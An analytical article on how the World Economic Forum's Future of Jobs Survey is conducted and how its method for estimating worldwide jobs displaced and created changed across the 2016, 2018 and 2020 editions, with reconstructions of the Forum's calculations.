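# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Survey: how it is conducted and how its method changed from 2016 to 2025

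## What the Future of Jobs Survey is and whom it covers

The Future of Jobs Survey is a questionnaire for senior executives of large employers. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, started it in 2015. The survey covers which occupations in the executives' companies will grow or shrink over roughly the next five years, which technologies the companies will adopt, and how they plan to hire and train. Each round of answers forms the core of a Future of Jobs Report. Five editions of the report appeared between January 2016 and January 2025.

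The Future of Jobs reports are best known for their worldwide totals of jobs gained and lost. The Forum calculates these totals from executives' answers about their own companies, and the calculation has changed from edition to edition. Executives don't supply the totals themselves. An executive at a bank, for example, may know a good deal about the bank's plans for its tellers but has no special knowledge of teller jobs worldwide.

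The preface to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) calls the series "bi-annual", meaning every second year, but the gap between editions has ranged from 20 to 32 months. The forecast period also varies. The first edition, *The Future of Jobs* (2016), looked ahead from 2015 to 2020, and the 2025 edition looks from 2025 to 2030. *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018) describes a rolling five-year outlook but gives the period as 2018–2022, which is five years only if both the first and last years are counted. The same is true of the 2023–2027 period in the *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023). In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), the appendix on method gives a horizon of 2024, while the headline job totals refer to 2025. Comparing totals from two editions therefore requires checking how many years each one covers.

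### Who answers

The World Economic Forum wants answers from people who know a company's staffing plans. In 2016 nearly half of the respondents were global chief human resources officers, and another third were board members or other top executives. The Forum published a more detailed breakdown for 2020: 12% chief executives, 59% top executives, 25% middle-level executives and 3% others, such as consultants. Just over half of the 2020 respondents worked in human resources departments. Middle-level executives can be suitable respondents, since a manager in workforce planning may know the headcounts better than the chief executive does.

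Executives fill in the questionnaire online. The Forum sends it to companies in its own network and relies on local organisations to reach others. For the 2025 edition, these organisations included the Confederation of Indian Industry, Waseda University in Japan and the Egyptian Center for Economic Studies. The Forum instructs them to approach the largest multinational and national companies, by revenue or by staff, so the sample is not random. The questionnaire has shrunk from 49 questions in 2020 to 44 in 2023 and 38 in 2025, while the number of languages has risen from four to twelve. It covers business trends, skills, training, hiring and the division of work between people and machines, as well as job numbers. The Forum also publishes data from other companies alongside the survey answers. The payroll firm ADP, the course provider Coursera, the job site Indeed and the networking site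 LinkedIn contributed data to the 2025 edition.

The survey covers only large employers. In 2016 the World Economic Forum conceded that only a minority of the world's more than three billion workers have a job with such a company, but argued that these companies act as anchors for smaller firms and set the pace at which skills and occupations change. That is a good reason to survey them, but it does not show that a small supplier will cut its bookkeepers at the same rate as the multinational it sells to. A worldwide total that covers employers of every size has to assume that jobs in small and large firms change at roughly the same rate.

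### From answers to a worldwide total

Each edition reaches its total by some version of the same four steps.

1. Executives name the occupations that they expect to grow in their company and those that they expect to shrink.
2. They estimate how large the change will be, in several editions by giving the share of staff that these occupations make up now and will make up at the end of the period.
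3. The Forum averages the answers across companies, which gives a rate of change.
4. The Forum applies that rate to an official count of workers and so turns a percentage into a number of jobs.

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. If the companies that name data entry clerks expect, on average, to employ 20% fewer of them in five years, and official statistics count 10 million such clerks, the estimate is 2 million displaced jobs. If companies also expect to employ 30% more software developers, and the official count is 5 million, the estimate is 1.5 million created jobs.

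Net growth is created jobs minus displaced jobs, here a loss of 0.5 million, or about 3% of the starting workforce of 15 million. Churn is created jobs plus displaced jobs, divided by the same starting workforce, here 3.5 million out of 15 million, or about 23%. Net growth can be small even when many jobs are created and displaced, and a new job for a developer does not help a clerk who has lost one. The Forum counts only structural change as churn, so it leaves out people who change employer for personal reasons. The World Economic Forum presented the 2023 edition as the first to estimate churn, although the 2018 report had already used the phrase "job churn" for its totals.

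In the fourth step, the Forum extrapolates rates from the companies that answered to a far larger workforce, assuming that the same rates hold there. The editions differ most in this step. In 2016 the Forum calculated a net number of jobs only as an illustration. In 2018 it applied the rates to the estimated workforce of large firms outside agriculture, and since 2023 it has calculated a separate figure for each role, meaning a single occupation.

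For calculations by role, the Forum must match the occupations in its questionnaire to those in the employment statistics, which use a different system. The questionnaire uses an adapted version of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of 974 occupations in about 20 job families, such as office and administrative work. The employment counts come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, which sorts workers by its own International Standard Classification of Occupations (currently ISCO-08). The Forum modifies and extends a table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics that links the two systems. They match only loosely, and when the Forum harmonised the lists for the 2016 edition, O*NET's 974 occupations shrank to around 350. The Forum has also added emerging roles to the questionnaire and has to decide which official category each belongs to.

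### The five samples

The number and type of responding companies have changed as much as the way the rates are calculated. The last column below shows the average number of employees represented per company.

| Edition | Survey dates | Responding firms | Employees represented | Industries | Economies | Employees per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First half of 2015 | 371 | 13.5 million | 9 | 13, plus 2 regional groups | 36,500 |
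| 2018 | November 2017 to July 2018 | 313 | 15.1 million | 12 | 20 | 48,300 |
| 2020 | January to September 2020 | 291 | 7.7 million | 15 | 26 | 26,500 |
| 2023 | November 2022 to February 2023 | 803 | 11.3 million | 27 | 45 | 14,100 |
| 2025 | May to September 2024 | 1,043 | 14.1 million | 22 | 55 | 13,500 |

For a few entries, the editions themselves are slightly inconsistent. The 2018 appendix on method gives the survey dates shown here, but the introduction gives the first half of 2018. The 2023 preface gives the number of economies as 45, while the appendix lists 46. The 2025 edition says in one passage that the survey ended in September and in another that it ended in August. These discrepancies don't affect the results much.

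For the 2025 edition, 1,043 companies submitted one response each. The 14.1 million "employees represented" are the total staff of those companies, not the number of people who answered the survey.

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of responding firms more than tripled, while the number of employees they represented less than doubled and remained below its 2018 level. The average size of responding firms therefore fell, from about 48,000 employees in 2018 to about 13,500 in 2025.

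The median company was much smaller than the average of 48,000 employees. According to the size breakdown that the World Economic Forum published for 2018, 42% of the firms had up to 5,000 employees and another 11% had between 5,000 and 10,000, which puts the median in the second band. About 72 companies, or 23%, had more than 50,000. The other firms could have employed at most about 4.4 million people, even if each was at the top of its size band, so those 72 must have accounted for more than 10 million of the 15.1 million employees represented. A few very large companies joining or leaving can change this total by millions, so it is a poor guide to how much evidence an edition rests on.

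The average probably fell because the survey now reaches more companies that are large in their own country but small beside a global corporation. Multinationals made up 65% of the sample in 2020. Half of the companies operated in more than one economy in 2023, and slightly more than half did in 2025. The definitions may not match exactly, but the lower share since 2020 fits this explanation. A lower entry threshold cannot explain the latest figure, because the Forum raised the threshold from 100 employees in 2020 and 2023 to 500 in 2025.

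The change in size affects the third step, averaging. In the 2025 edition, the Forum starts from a simple mean of the answers for each role, so a firm of 600 people counts as much as a firm of 200,000. With more medium-sized firms in the sample, their plans have more influence on the result. Part of any difference between the 2018 and 2025 outlooks may therefore come from the change in the sample rather than from executives changing their minds.

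The number of industries rose from 9 to 27 and then fell to 22. Much of this change is relabelling. In 2018 the Forum treated banking, insurance and investors as one group, and in 2023 it split insurance and pensions from the rest of finance. The number fell after 2023 partly because the 2025 list has one group for professional services instead of three. The 2025 list also has no groups for care and personal services; media, entertainment and sports; or non-governmental and membership organisations. A change in the number of industries can therefore reflect either how finely the Forum divides the economy or a real loss of coverage.

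The list of economies grew with every edition, but some entries overlap or combine several countries. In the 2023 and 2025 surveys, a company could associate itself with up to ten economies and three industries, so the 55 economies of 2025 are overlapping groups of companies. A multinational's answers can appear in the results for Brazil, Germany and Japan at once. In 2016, the Forum had so few answers from some countries that it merged them into two regional groups, one for Southeast Asia and one for the Gulf states.

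The list of economies also changes between editions. Between 2023 and 2025, thirteen joined, including Nigeria, Norway and Zimbabwe, while Finland, Georgia, Pakistan and Taiwan left. Only eleven appear under their own names in all five editions: Australia, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Forum put the listed economies' share of world output at 88% in both 2023 and 2025, so the newcomers added little economic weight.

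### Who is missing

Every edition leaves out informal work, meaning work without a formal wage contract, such as street vending. In 2016 the World Economic Forum cited a World Bank estimate that roughly half of the world's working population were small farmers or self-employed people in low-productivity activities. The survey provides no direct evidence about their future, and this gap is widest in poorer countries, where fewer people work for large firms.

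Every edition of the survey also largely omits small enterprises. About a sixth of the companies in the 2016 sample were fast-growing firms with up to 500 employees, which the Forum deliberately included because such firms create many new jobs. In 2018 the Forum placed small and medium-sized enterprises outside the scope of the report, yet 12% of the responding companies had 100 employees or fewer. The samples contain too few small firms to show whether their plans differ from those of large employers.

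It is less clear whether the survey covers the public sector. For 2016, the Forum obtained enough responses from state-owned companies but not from government departments. In 2023, it declared the public sector out of scope but still listed "Government and Public Sector" among the 27 industries. By 2025, it had dropped the exclusion and kept the industry on the list.

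## The 2016 edition and its estimate of 5.1 million jobs lost

In the first edition, the World Economic Forum estimated that 15 economies would lose a net 5.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020, with 7.1 million jobs displaced and 2 million created. The Forum called the calculation illustrative and published most of the numbers behind it, so readers can repeat it. Repeating it shows that the estimate covers far fewer workers than the 15 economies have, and raises doubt about whether the rates apply to one year or to five.

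### The target list and the replies

The Forum drew up a list of 2,450 companies. It started with the 100 largest employers worldwide in each industry sector, using the company databases Hoovers and Bloomberg. It then added the 50 largest employers in each target country, unless they were already on the list. This step added no American companies, because the 50 largest American employers all ranked among the top 100 in their industries. Few of South Africa's largest employers did, so the Forum added most of them at this step. It also picked some fast-growing small and medium-sized companies through its own network.

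Of these 2,450 companies, 371 replied, or about 15%. The low response rate may have biased the results, because executives who fill in a long questionnaire about their workforce may run companies that plan differently from the rest. The appendix on method doesn't compare the firms that replied with those that did not. The World Economic Forum pointed out in its press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), that the sample included more than 150 of the Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest companies by revenue, but the size of these firms doesn't show whether the sample was typical.

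Most of the results on jobs count answers about occupations rather than companies. A company could answer for several occupations and had to tie each answer to a particular country. The 371 companies gave 1,346 answers, an average of 3.6 each. The Forum published separate results for a country only if it had at least 30 answers about jobs there, which eight or nine companies giving the average number of answers could supply. Some country results seem to be based on very few companies. In the profile of the Gulf states, the percentages for workforce strategies and for barriers to change are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that about nine companies answered those questions.

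The Forum originally aimed to cover the three largest economies, by output or population, in every world region. It dropped Argentina, Colombia, Egypt, Nigeria, Russia and South Korea because too few companies there replied, which left South Africa as the only African country. The Forum attributed the low response to the sensitivity of the topic, worries about confidentiality and differences in business culture.

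The questionnaire had four parts:

- **Drivers of change:** which trends, such as cloud technology or ageing populations, would most affect the company's industry.
- **Employment trends:** which occupations mattered to the company, and how their numbers would change by 2020.
- **Skills stability:** which five skills each occupation used most in 2015, and which five it would use most in 2020.
- **Workforce strategy:** how the company planned to prepare, and what stood in its way.

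Only the part on employment trends feeds into the 5.1 million.

### From answers to a rate for each job family

Executives gave many answers about common occupations and very few about others, so the Forum reported rates for whole job families rather than for single occupations. It averaged the answers with this formula:

rate for the family = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here r is the expected change in one occupation and n is the number of answers about that occupation. The weights are therefore counts of answers, not workers. The World Economic Forum justified this with the "simplifying assumption" that occupations executives mention more often also employ more people.

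A hypothetical example shows how this assumption can affect the result. Suppose a job family has two occupations, and the survey receives thirty answers of 2% growth for one and ten answers of a 6% decline for the other. The formula gives the family a rate of zero. But if the declining occupation employs three times as many people as the growing one, the correct rate is −4%.

The assumption is doubtful because the Forum asked executives to name both the occupations that made up the bulk of their staff and specialist occupations that were crucial to the business but might employ few people. An occupation such as research engineer could therefore be named often only because it was crucial. The Forum also used official US employment projections to "sense-check and calibrate" the results, but the appendix does not show how much this changed any rate.

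### How the total adds up

To convert its survey rates into numbers of jobs, the Forum applied them to a base workforce, the number of workers in each job family, which it estimated from employment statistics. Office and administrative work had 96.9 million workers and a rate of −4.91%, which gives a loss of 4.76 million jobs. Manufacturing and production had 98.7 million workers and a rate of −1.63%, which gives a loss of 1.61 million. The full calculation covers 12 job families.

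| Job family | Workers (millions) | Rate | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 96.9 | −4.91% | −4,759,000 |
| Manufacturing and production | 98.7 | −1.63% | −1,609,000 |
| Construction and extraction | 53.4 | −0.93% | −497,000 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 14.6 | −1.03% | −151,000 |
| Legal | 6.6 | −1.66% | −109,000 |
| Installation and maintenance | 26.9 | −0.15% | −40,000 |
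| Education and training | 14.7 | +0.45% | +66,000 |
| Sales | 65.8 | +0.46% | +303,000 |
| Architecture and engineering | 12.5 | +2.71% | +339,000 |
| Computer and mathematical | 12.6 | +3.21% | +405,000 |
| Management | 42.8 | +0.97% | +416,000 |
| Business and financial operations | 70.3 | +0.70% | +492,000 |
| **All 12 families** | **515.8** | | **−5,144,000** |

The Forum's table of rates has no entry for legal work or for education and training, so the rates shown here for those two are calculated from the other columns. For the other ten, multiplying workers by rate gives the Forum's published figure to the nearest thousand.

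The losses add up to 7.17 million jobs and the gains to 2.02 million. The Forum gave the gains as 2 million in the report and 2.1 million in the press release, a negligible difference. Office work accounts for two thirds of the losses, and without it the net loss would be less than 0.4 million. The estimate of 5.1 million therefore depends mostly on one survey rate, the −4.91% for office work.

The survey produced a worldwide loss even though executives expected employment to grow in eight of the nine industries, all except healthcare, and the Forum described a "modestly positive outlook" across most sectors. The results differ because they are weighted differently. The industry averages weight each occupation by the answers about it, regardless of how many people work in it. In the worldwide total, a job family of 97 million office workers counts for nearly eight times as much as one of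 12.6 million computer specialists.

### What the total leaves out

The 15 economies had about 1.86 billion workers, or 65% of the world's workforce. China had 770 million of them, but the World Economic Forum acknowledged that it had no comparable count of Chinese workers by job family. Excluding China leaves about 1.09 billion, which fits the Forum's workforce table, where the 19 job families total 1.08 billion.

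Seven of those 19 families have no estimated change in jobs:

- farming, fishing and forestry (264 million workers)
- hospitality and food (90 million)
- transport and logistics (80 million)
- personal care and service (55 million)
- community, social and protective services (39 million)
- healthcare practitioners (19 million)
- life, physical and social sciences (16 million)

Together they employ about 562 million people. The calculation therefore covers the other 516 million, about 28% of the workers in the 15 economies and 18% of the world's workforce.

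The Forum explained that large multinationals employ few people in hospitality, personal care, social and protective services, and healthcare, so it had too few answers about them. The omission of transport and logistics is more of a problem, because the Forum reported that companies in aviation, cars and shipping expected significant growth in these jobs. If jobs in the seven missing families grew by just 0.9% in total, the growth would cancel the entire net loss. Without farming, the other six would have to grow by 1.7%. The survey provides no basis for judging whether they would, so it is uncertain whether there would be a net loss at all. The Forum wrote in *Preparing the Future Workforce* that it held its second survey partly to "reassess its 2016 findings", and the 2018 total was positive.

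The base workforce figures have other problems. According to the user's guide to the country profiles, the Forum had no comparable data for India either, and the Indian profile is blank. Yet the workforce table seems to include India, because it lists 264 million farm workers. The profiles of the other economies, excluding China and the United States, list only about 58 million in total. American farms employ a few million more, and only India could supply most of the difference. For Southeast Asia, the workforce estimates in the profile come from Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, while the survey answers came from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The estimates for the Gulf states use data from Saudi Arabia alone.

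The press release included none of this. In it, the World Economic Forum attributed the net loss to 15 economies with 65% of the global workforce and called its predictions "relatively conservative". News reports did the same. The Jamaica Observer (2016), for instance, listed China among the economies the Forum had analysed to reach the figure. The Forum also repeated the 5.1 million figure in a separate executive summary, without the workforce table or the note on China.

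The press release went further than the report, in which the Forum chose to calculate absolute numbers only for the sample as a whole. In the press release, the Forum named five economies where it expected more jobs to be created than displaced (Southeast Asia, Mexico, the United Kingdom, the United States and Turkey). It expected a net loss in all the others, including China, for which it had no usable headcounts.

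The Forum also split the total between men and women, using the share of women that companies reported for each job family. By this estimate, women would lose more than five jobs for every job they gained, and men about three. This comparison has the same gaps as the total, so it leaves out nursing and personal care, which employ many women.

### Annual rates or five-year rates?

The rates in the table above have an ambiguous label. The World Economic Forum called them "compound growth rates for the 2015–2020 period" and explained in the appendix that a compound annual growth rate is the steady rate at which a quantity would have grown. The Forum applied each rate only once. Such a rate ordinarily applies to each year, so a five-year forecast would apply it five times, and office work would shrink to 0.9509⁵, or 77.7%, of its starting size.

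The choice makes a large difference to the result.

| | Rate covers all five years | Rate applies to each year |
|---|---|---|
| Change in office and administrative jobs | −4.9% | −22.3% |
| Jobs displaced, 12 families | 7.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Jobs created, 12 families | 2.0 million | 10.4 million |
| Net change | −5.1 million | −22.8 million |

If the rates are annual, 5.1 million is the estimated loss for a single year, and the five-year loss is more than four times as large. If the rates cover the whole five years, the 5.1 million is calculated correctly, but the rates are wrongly labelled as annual.

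There is evidence for both readings. The Forum's wording suggests annual rates. It classed any decline of more than 5% as "strong" and warned that office functions were at risk of being "decimated", which would be odd language for a fall of 4.9% over five years, or about 1% a year.

However, the published rates look like plain averages of what executives answered, rather than five-year totals converted into compound annual rates. Many of the rates for industries and trends are round, such as 5.00%, 2.50%, 1.25% and −7.00%. Averages like these arise when people answer in steps of five percentage points. For example, one answer of 5% and three of zero average 1.25%. Converting five-year totals would rarely produce such round rates, since growth of 10% over five years becomes 1.92% a year. If executives were asked about total change up to 2020, the headcounts are right. But they could also have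 been asked about annual change, and the appendix does not reproduce the question's wording.

The appendix doesn't settle whether the rates are annual or cover all five years. The total of 5.1 million jobs lost for 2015–2020 makes sense only if they cover all five years, so it would be a mistake to quote that total alongside an annual decline of 4.91% in office work.

### Can large firms stand for a labour market?

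Even if the rates are right, the calculation assumes that 371 mostly large companies that chose to reply represent 516 million workers. The Forum's main defence is that large employers act as anchors for smaller ones. It also said that a handful of companies dominate some industries, including energy, mining and information technology. In those industries, a survey of the largest employers covers much of the workforce directly.

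The argument about concentration is sound for the industries named, but it mostly doesn't apply to office and administrative work, which exists in companies of every size and accounts for most of the estimated job losses.

The anchor argument has a different weakness, which is that cuts at a large firm can create jobs at a smaller one. When a multinational hands its bookkeeping to an outside contractor, it cuts clerical jobs and the contractor hires. Executives in the 2016 survey chose flexible work as the most important trend, and the Forum's definition of it included a shrinking core of permanent staff supported by outside contractors and colleagues in other countries. Some of the predicted fall in office jobs may therefore be jobs moving to other employers. A survey of large companies would record the jobs they cut but miss many of those their contractors add.

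In its appendix, the Forum urged caution in generalising from the findings to a whole industry or country, and concluded that they apply mainly to larger firms. It hoped its trend data would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong". These warnings are hard to reconcile with a worldwide total given to the nearest 100,000 jobs.

*The future of work goes beyond the predictions of the World Economic Forum*, an article on the 2018 edition from the technology publisher O'Reilly, objects that the Forum asked only executives of existing, mostly big companies. Such a survey misses jobs in companies not yet founded, in nonprofits and in informal work, and adjusting for company size would not solve this. The criticism also applies to the 2016 edition, although including fast-growing firms in that sample partly addressed the problem.

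## The 2018 and 2020 editions: scaling up from large firms

For its second survey, the World Economic Forum asked companies about the make-up of their own workforce and applied the answers only to large firms, rather than extrapolating to employers of every size as it had before. The totals were still much bigger than in 2016. In 2018 the Forum estimated that 75 million jobs would be displaced and 133 million created by 2022. In 2020 it estimated that 85 million would be displaced and 97 million created by 2025. The net total was negative in 2016 and positive in both later editions, but the change of method could have reversed the sign even if employers' expectations had stayed the same.

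### The new questionnaire and sample

The 2018 questionnaire had three parts, according to the World Economic Forum's appendix on method. The first covered trends, technologies and the obstacles to adopting them, the second covered occupations, tasks and skills, and the third covered plans for training and hiring. Only the second part contributed to the job totals. It asked executives which roles they expected to grow, stay stable or decline, and what share of their workforce each group made up in 2018 and would make up in 2022.

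The first survey, in 2016, had asked a different question. According to Zahidi and Leopold (2016), in their article for the Forum, *What is the future of your job?*, it asked executives to imagine how jobs in their industry would change. Executives know their own payroll better than their industry's, so the new question was better in this respect.

The Forum also changed how it found companies. It relied more on regional partners and asked them to draw on a cross-section of leading companies, including some of their country's top 100 employers by staff or revenue. It wanted more than two fifths of the companies to be large multinationals. It chose which countries to report on after the responces came in, based on the number of responses, how many of the companies had their headquarters in the country, and how varied the companies were. The appendix doesn't give the number of companies approached,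 so the response rate can't be compared with the 15% in 2016.

### From 15 million employees to a billion

The companies expected the following changes in their workforce.

| Group of roles | Share in 2018 | Expected share in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | 31% | 21% |
| Stable | 48% | 48% |
| Emerging | 16% | 27% |
| Other | 5% | 4% |

For the 15.1 million employees in the sample, the World Economic Forum translated these shares into 0.98 million jobs lost and 1.74 million gained. An endnote outlines how it got from there to worldwide totals:

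1. The Forum took the ILO's figures for employment outside agriculture, an estimate for 2018 and a projection for 2022.
2. It reduced both figures to the part employed by large businesses, using estimates from the World Bank, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It assumed that this part would stay the same until 2022.
3. It applied the companies' workforce shares to the results.

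The third step amounts to this calculation, where B is the number of people working for large firms:

displaced jobs = (31% × B in 2018) − (21% × B in 2022)

created jobs = (27% × B in 2022) − (16% × B in 2018)

The Forum did not publish B or the size at which a business counts as large. But 75 million is about 76 times 0.98 million, and 133 million is about 76 times 1.74 million. If each of the 15.1 million employees in the sample represents 76 workers, the base workforce is about 1.16 billion, roughly a third of the world's workers.

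That figure is only approximate, because the sample totals don't follow from the published shares. A fall of ten percentage points among 15.1 million employees is 1.5 million jobs, but the sample total is 0.98 million. The gain of eleven points, or 1.66 million jobs, is closer to its sample total. Growth in the companies' total workforce would not explain both totals, because the 17% growth needed to bring the loss down to 0.98 million would raise the gain to 2.35 million.

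There are at least two possible explanations. The Forum may have averaged the shares across companies but added up the job losses employee by employee, which would mean the biggest companies expected smaller declines than the rest. Alternatively, some companies may have skipped the question. The published figures are consistent if the companies that answered had about 12.6 million employees and expected to grow by about a tenth. In that case, the worldwide base would be smaller, about 0.96 billion in 2018.

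In the report, the Forum described these totals as one of "a range of estimates", though it did not publish the others, and urged caution because they covered only part of global employment. It added that a study of smaller firms, or one that took fuller account of health, care and education, might lead to a different view. In the headline of its press release, *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018), the Forum instead promised 58 million net new jobs. This is the least reliable of the three numbers because it is the difference between two rough estimates, and a modest error in either can change it a great deal.

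### Why a loss of 5.1 million became a gain of 58 million

According to the news site WRAL TechWire, the report attributed the brighter outlook to businesses having a better sense of the opportunities. That may be part of the reason, but the two totals can't show it.

The main problem with the 2018 question is that it asked about shares, which always add up to 100%. If a company expects to shrink from 10,000 employees to 5,000 by halving every role, its shares stay the same and its answer shows no job losses. And if the stable roles keep their 48%, a ten-point fall in the declining roles must be matched almost entirely by a rise in the emerging ones. The Forum reported that new roles would fully offset the decline, but that result follows largely from the use of shares.

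The Forum therefore took the growth of the total workforce from the ILO's projections, not from executives. With a round base of 1 billion workers and the published shares, the formulas above give 100 million displaced jobs and 110 million created ones if the base stays constant, a net gain of 10 million. If the base grows by 10% in four years, they give 79 million and 137 million, a net gain of 58 million. This matches the Forum's own total exactly, but the match proves little because the Forum did not publish the growth rate it used. Still, most of the 58 million may well be ordinary growth in employment.

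The 2016 calculation had no such growth in it, because the Forum applied each rate to a fixed number of workers. It also differed in other ways:

- It covered 516 million workers, less than half of the 1.16 billion implied for 2018.
- It weighted each job family by official headcounts, so office work dominated the result. In 2018, clerical work counted only as much as it did in the payrolls of the responding companies.
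- It had no separate group for emerging roles.

The Forum didn't ask the same question in both editions, so the answers can't show whether employers had become more optimistic. Other answers from the 2018 survey are less optimistic than the headline result. Half of the companies expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce by 2022, while 38% expected to expand their workforce and 28% expected to expand it because of automation. These are percentages of companies, not jobs, so they can't be used to calculate the net change in jobs. They do, however, cover the size of the workforce, which the question about shares leaves out.

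### The 2020 totals

In 2020 the companies expected declining roles to fall from 15.4% of their workforce to 9% by 2025, and emerging roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. The 6.4-point decline is larger than the 5.7-point rise, so a workforce of constant size would lose more jobs than it gained. Yet the World Economic Forum estimated that 85 million jobs would be displaced and 97 million created, a net gain of 12 million. It said it had extrapolated from the survey figures, but did not explain in the notes or the appendix on method why the total is positive.

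The most likely explanation is that the Forum reused the 2018 method and applied the shares to a growing workforce. A base of 1.47 billion workers in 2020, growing to 1.57 billion in 2025, gives both published totals.

| | Base stays at 1.47 billion | Base grows to 1.57 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced jobs | 94 million | 85 million |
| Created jobs | 84 million | 97 million |
| Net change | −10 million | +12 million |

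Some pair of base figures will always fit two totals, so this reconstruction is not proof. But growth of about 7% in five years is plausible, and it would explain the puzzle. The example also shows that the 12 million is a poor measure of growth in total employment. The base grows by 99 million workers, but 87 million of them are in roles that the Forum placed in neither group, so neither total includes them.

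The Forum concluded that job creation was slowing while job destruction was accelerating. News reports compared the totals directly. The NZ Herald, for instance, set the forecast of 85 million jobs lost and 97 million created beside the 75 million and 133 million of two years earlier. The slowdown in job creation is clear on almost any reading, but the acceleration in job losses is doubtful, because the 75 million covered four years, 2018 to 2022, or about 19 million a year, while the 85 million covered five years, or 17 million a year.

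The base also changed. In 2018 the Forum described its totals as covering large firms worldwide, and in 2020 as covering 15 industries and 26 economies. The implied base grew by about 300 million workers in two years, far more than employment could have grown. Applied to the 2018 base of 1.16 billion workers, the 2020 shares would give about 67 million displaced jobs, fewer than the 75 million in the 2018 edition.

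Even the shares don't seem to measure the same thing in 2018 and 2020. In the 2018 survey, emerging roles made up 16% of the workforce, and companies expected them to reach 27% by 2022. In the 2020 survey, they made up 7.8%. The share of declining roles also halved, from 31% to 15.4%, already well below the 21% that companies had expected for 2022. The companies in the 2020 sample probably counted fewer roles as growing or declining, since growing occupations are unlikely to have lost half their share in two years.

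The pandemic makes the 2020 answers even harder to interpret. The Forum had already sent out the questionnaire when it added a section on COVID-19 in late February 2020. By 23 March, when most economies were feeling the effects of the pandemic, 24% of the companies had answered, and by mid-April 36% had. The results therefore combine the plans of about 70 companies that answered by 23 March with those of about 220 that answered later. The Forum warned that companies answering early might not have understood what the crisis meant for their workforce. It did not publish separate results for early and late answers, which would have shown how much the pandemic changed employers' plans.

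### The first partner data

Employers' expectations can be wrong, so for the 2018 edition the World Economic Forum also examined recent hiring, working with LinkedIn, which supplied data for 2013–2017. LinkedIn's analysts sorted hires into 653 occupations and calculated each occupation's monthly share of all hires in its industry. They then fitted a straight line to the monthly shares and used its slope to determine whether the occupation's share was rising or falling.

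In all eight industry groups, administrative assistants were among the ten fastest-falling occupations and software engineers were among the ten fastest-rising. Companies in the survey likewise expected fewer secretaries and more developers. The evidence on customer service is less clear. Customer service representatives were declining in five of the eight groups, while companies in the survey listed customer service workers among both growing and declining roles.

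The LinkedIn trends measure an occupation's share of hiring, which can fall even when the number of people hired rises, if hiring in other occupations grows faster. They also leave out departures, so an occupation with high staff turnover can have many hires without any growth in jobs.

For 2020 the World Economic Forum had four main data partners:

- **LinkedIn** tracked hiring during the pandemic, which in mid-April was 70% lower than a year earlier in France. It also traced how people had moved into emerging occupations since 2015.
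- **ADP** used its payroll records to follow American workers from February to May 2020. A quarter of them left or lost their jobs, and 82% of that quarter then dropped out of employment.
- **Coursera** supplied data on online courses, including how long learners need to master the skills for emerging occupations.
- **FutureFit AI**, a career-guidance company, used online profiles and CVs to trace the early careers of about 300,000 young Americans.

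None of these data appear to have entered the job totals. The 2018 endnote lists only survey answers and official statistics, and the Forum derived the 2020 totals from the companies' workforce shares. "Displaced" also has two meanings here. ADP uses it for workers who dropped out of its payroll records, including some who may have moved to an employer that doesn't use ADP. The 85 million displaced jobs are expected losses in declining roles over five years, so the two figures can't be meaningfully added or compared.

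### Machines took on less work than employers expected

One forecast from 2018 can be compared with later surveys. Companies estimated that machines and algorithms accounted for 29% of the hours spent on work tasks, and people for 71%. They expected the machines' share to reach 42% by 2022. In the press release, the Forum also predicted that machines would perform more than half of all current work tasks by 2025.

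The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) supplies the comparison.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

In 2018, companies expected the machines' share to rise by thirteen points, to 42%, by 2022. When the survey for the 2023 edition began in late 2022, it had risen by five. Companies in that edition expected it to reach 42% by 2027. The Forum acknowledged that businesses were automating more slowly than they had anticipated in 2020.

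Some of the shortfall may come from the samples, because the average company was much smaller in 2023 than in 2018 and smaller companies may have automated less. The wording is also a problem. In 2023 the World Economic Forum asked what proportion of the time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and so falls to human staff. Someone who took this literally would count as machine work everything that machines could do, including work that people still did. That would overstate the machines' share, so the true rise since 2018 may have been even smaller than five points.

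All these shares are executives' estimates, since companies don't normally record how many hours of "reasoning and decision-making" their software performs. Still, by executives' own later estimates, the shift in the division of labour between people and machines was well under half as large as they had expected. The Forum attributed the 75 million displaced jobs to this shift, so there is reason to suspect that the figure was too high. The smaller shift can't be used to calculate a corrected figure, because the Forum calculated the job totals from a separate question.

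### Why nobody can check the displaced jobs

The 2018 edition forecast that 75 million jobs would go by 2022. Official statistics can't show whether this happened, even in countries with excellent data. Labour statistics usually count how many people work in an occupation at a given time, so comparing two years gives only the net change, in which one employer's new jobs offset another's losses.

In the Forum's method, by contrast, each company decides which of its roles are declining. In the 2018 lists, customer service workers appear among both the new and the redundant roles, and general and operations managers appear among the new, redundant and stable ones. If, for example, a bank cut 1,000 customer service workers and an online shop hired 1,200, the Forum would count 1,000 displaced jobs and 1,200 created ones from their answers. Official statistics would show 200 more customer service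 workers and no displacement.

Records that follow individual employers could in principle recover the 1,000 lost jobs, but they would have to include occupations, which many such records lack, and cover large firms worldwide. An investigator would also need to know which firms the Forum counted as large and how many workers it started from, and the Forum published neither. The Forum also linked its totals to the changing division of labour between people and machines, while a count of lost jobs for 2018–2022 would include those lost because of the pandemic.

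The 2020 edition used official data to report that nearly 2.6 million American jobs were displaced between 2007 and 2018, citing research by Ding and Saenz Molina for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The accompanying chart shows the change in total employment in 20 occupations at high risk of automation, such as computer operators, file clerks and telemarketers. The data confirm that clerical occupations were shrinking, as executives in the surveys also expected. But these are net changes in one country, so their sum does not measure the same thing as the 75 million or the 85 million.

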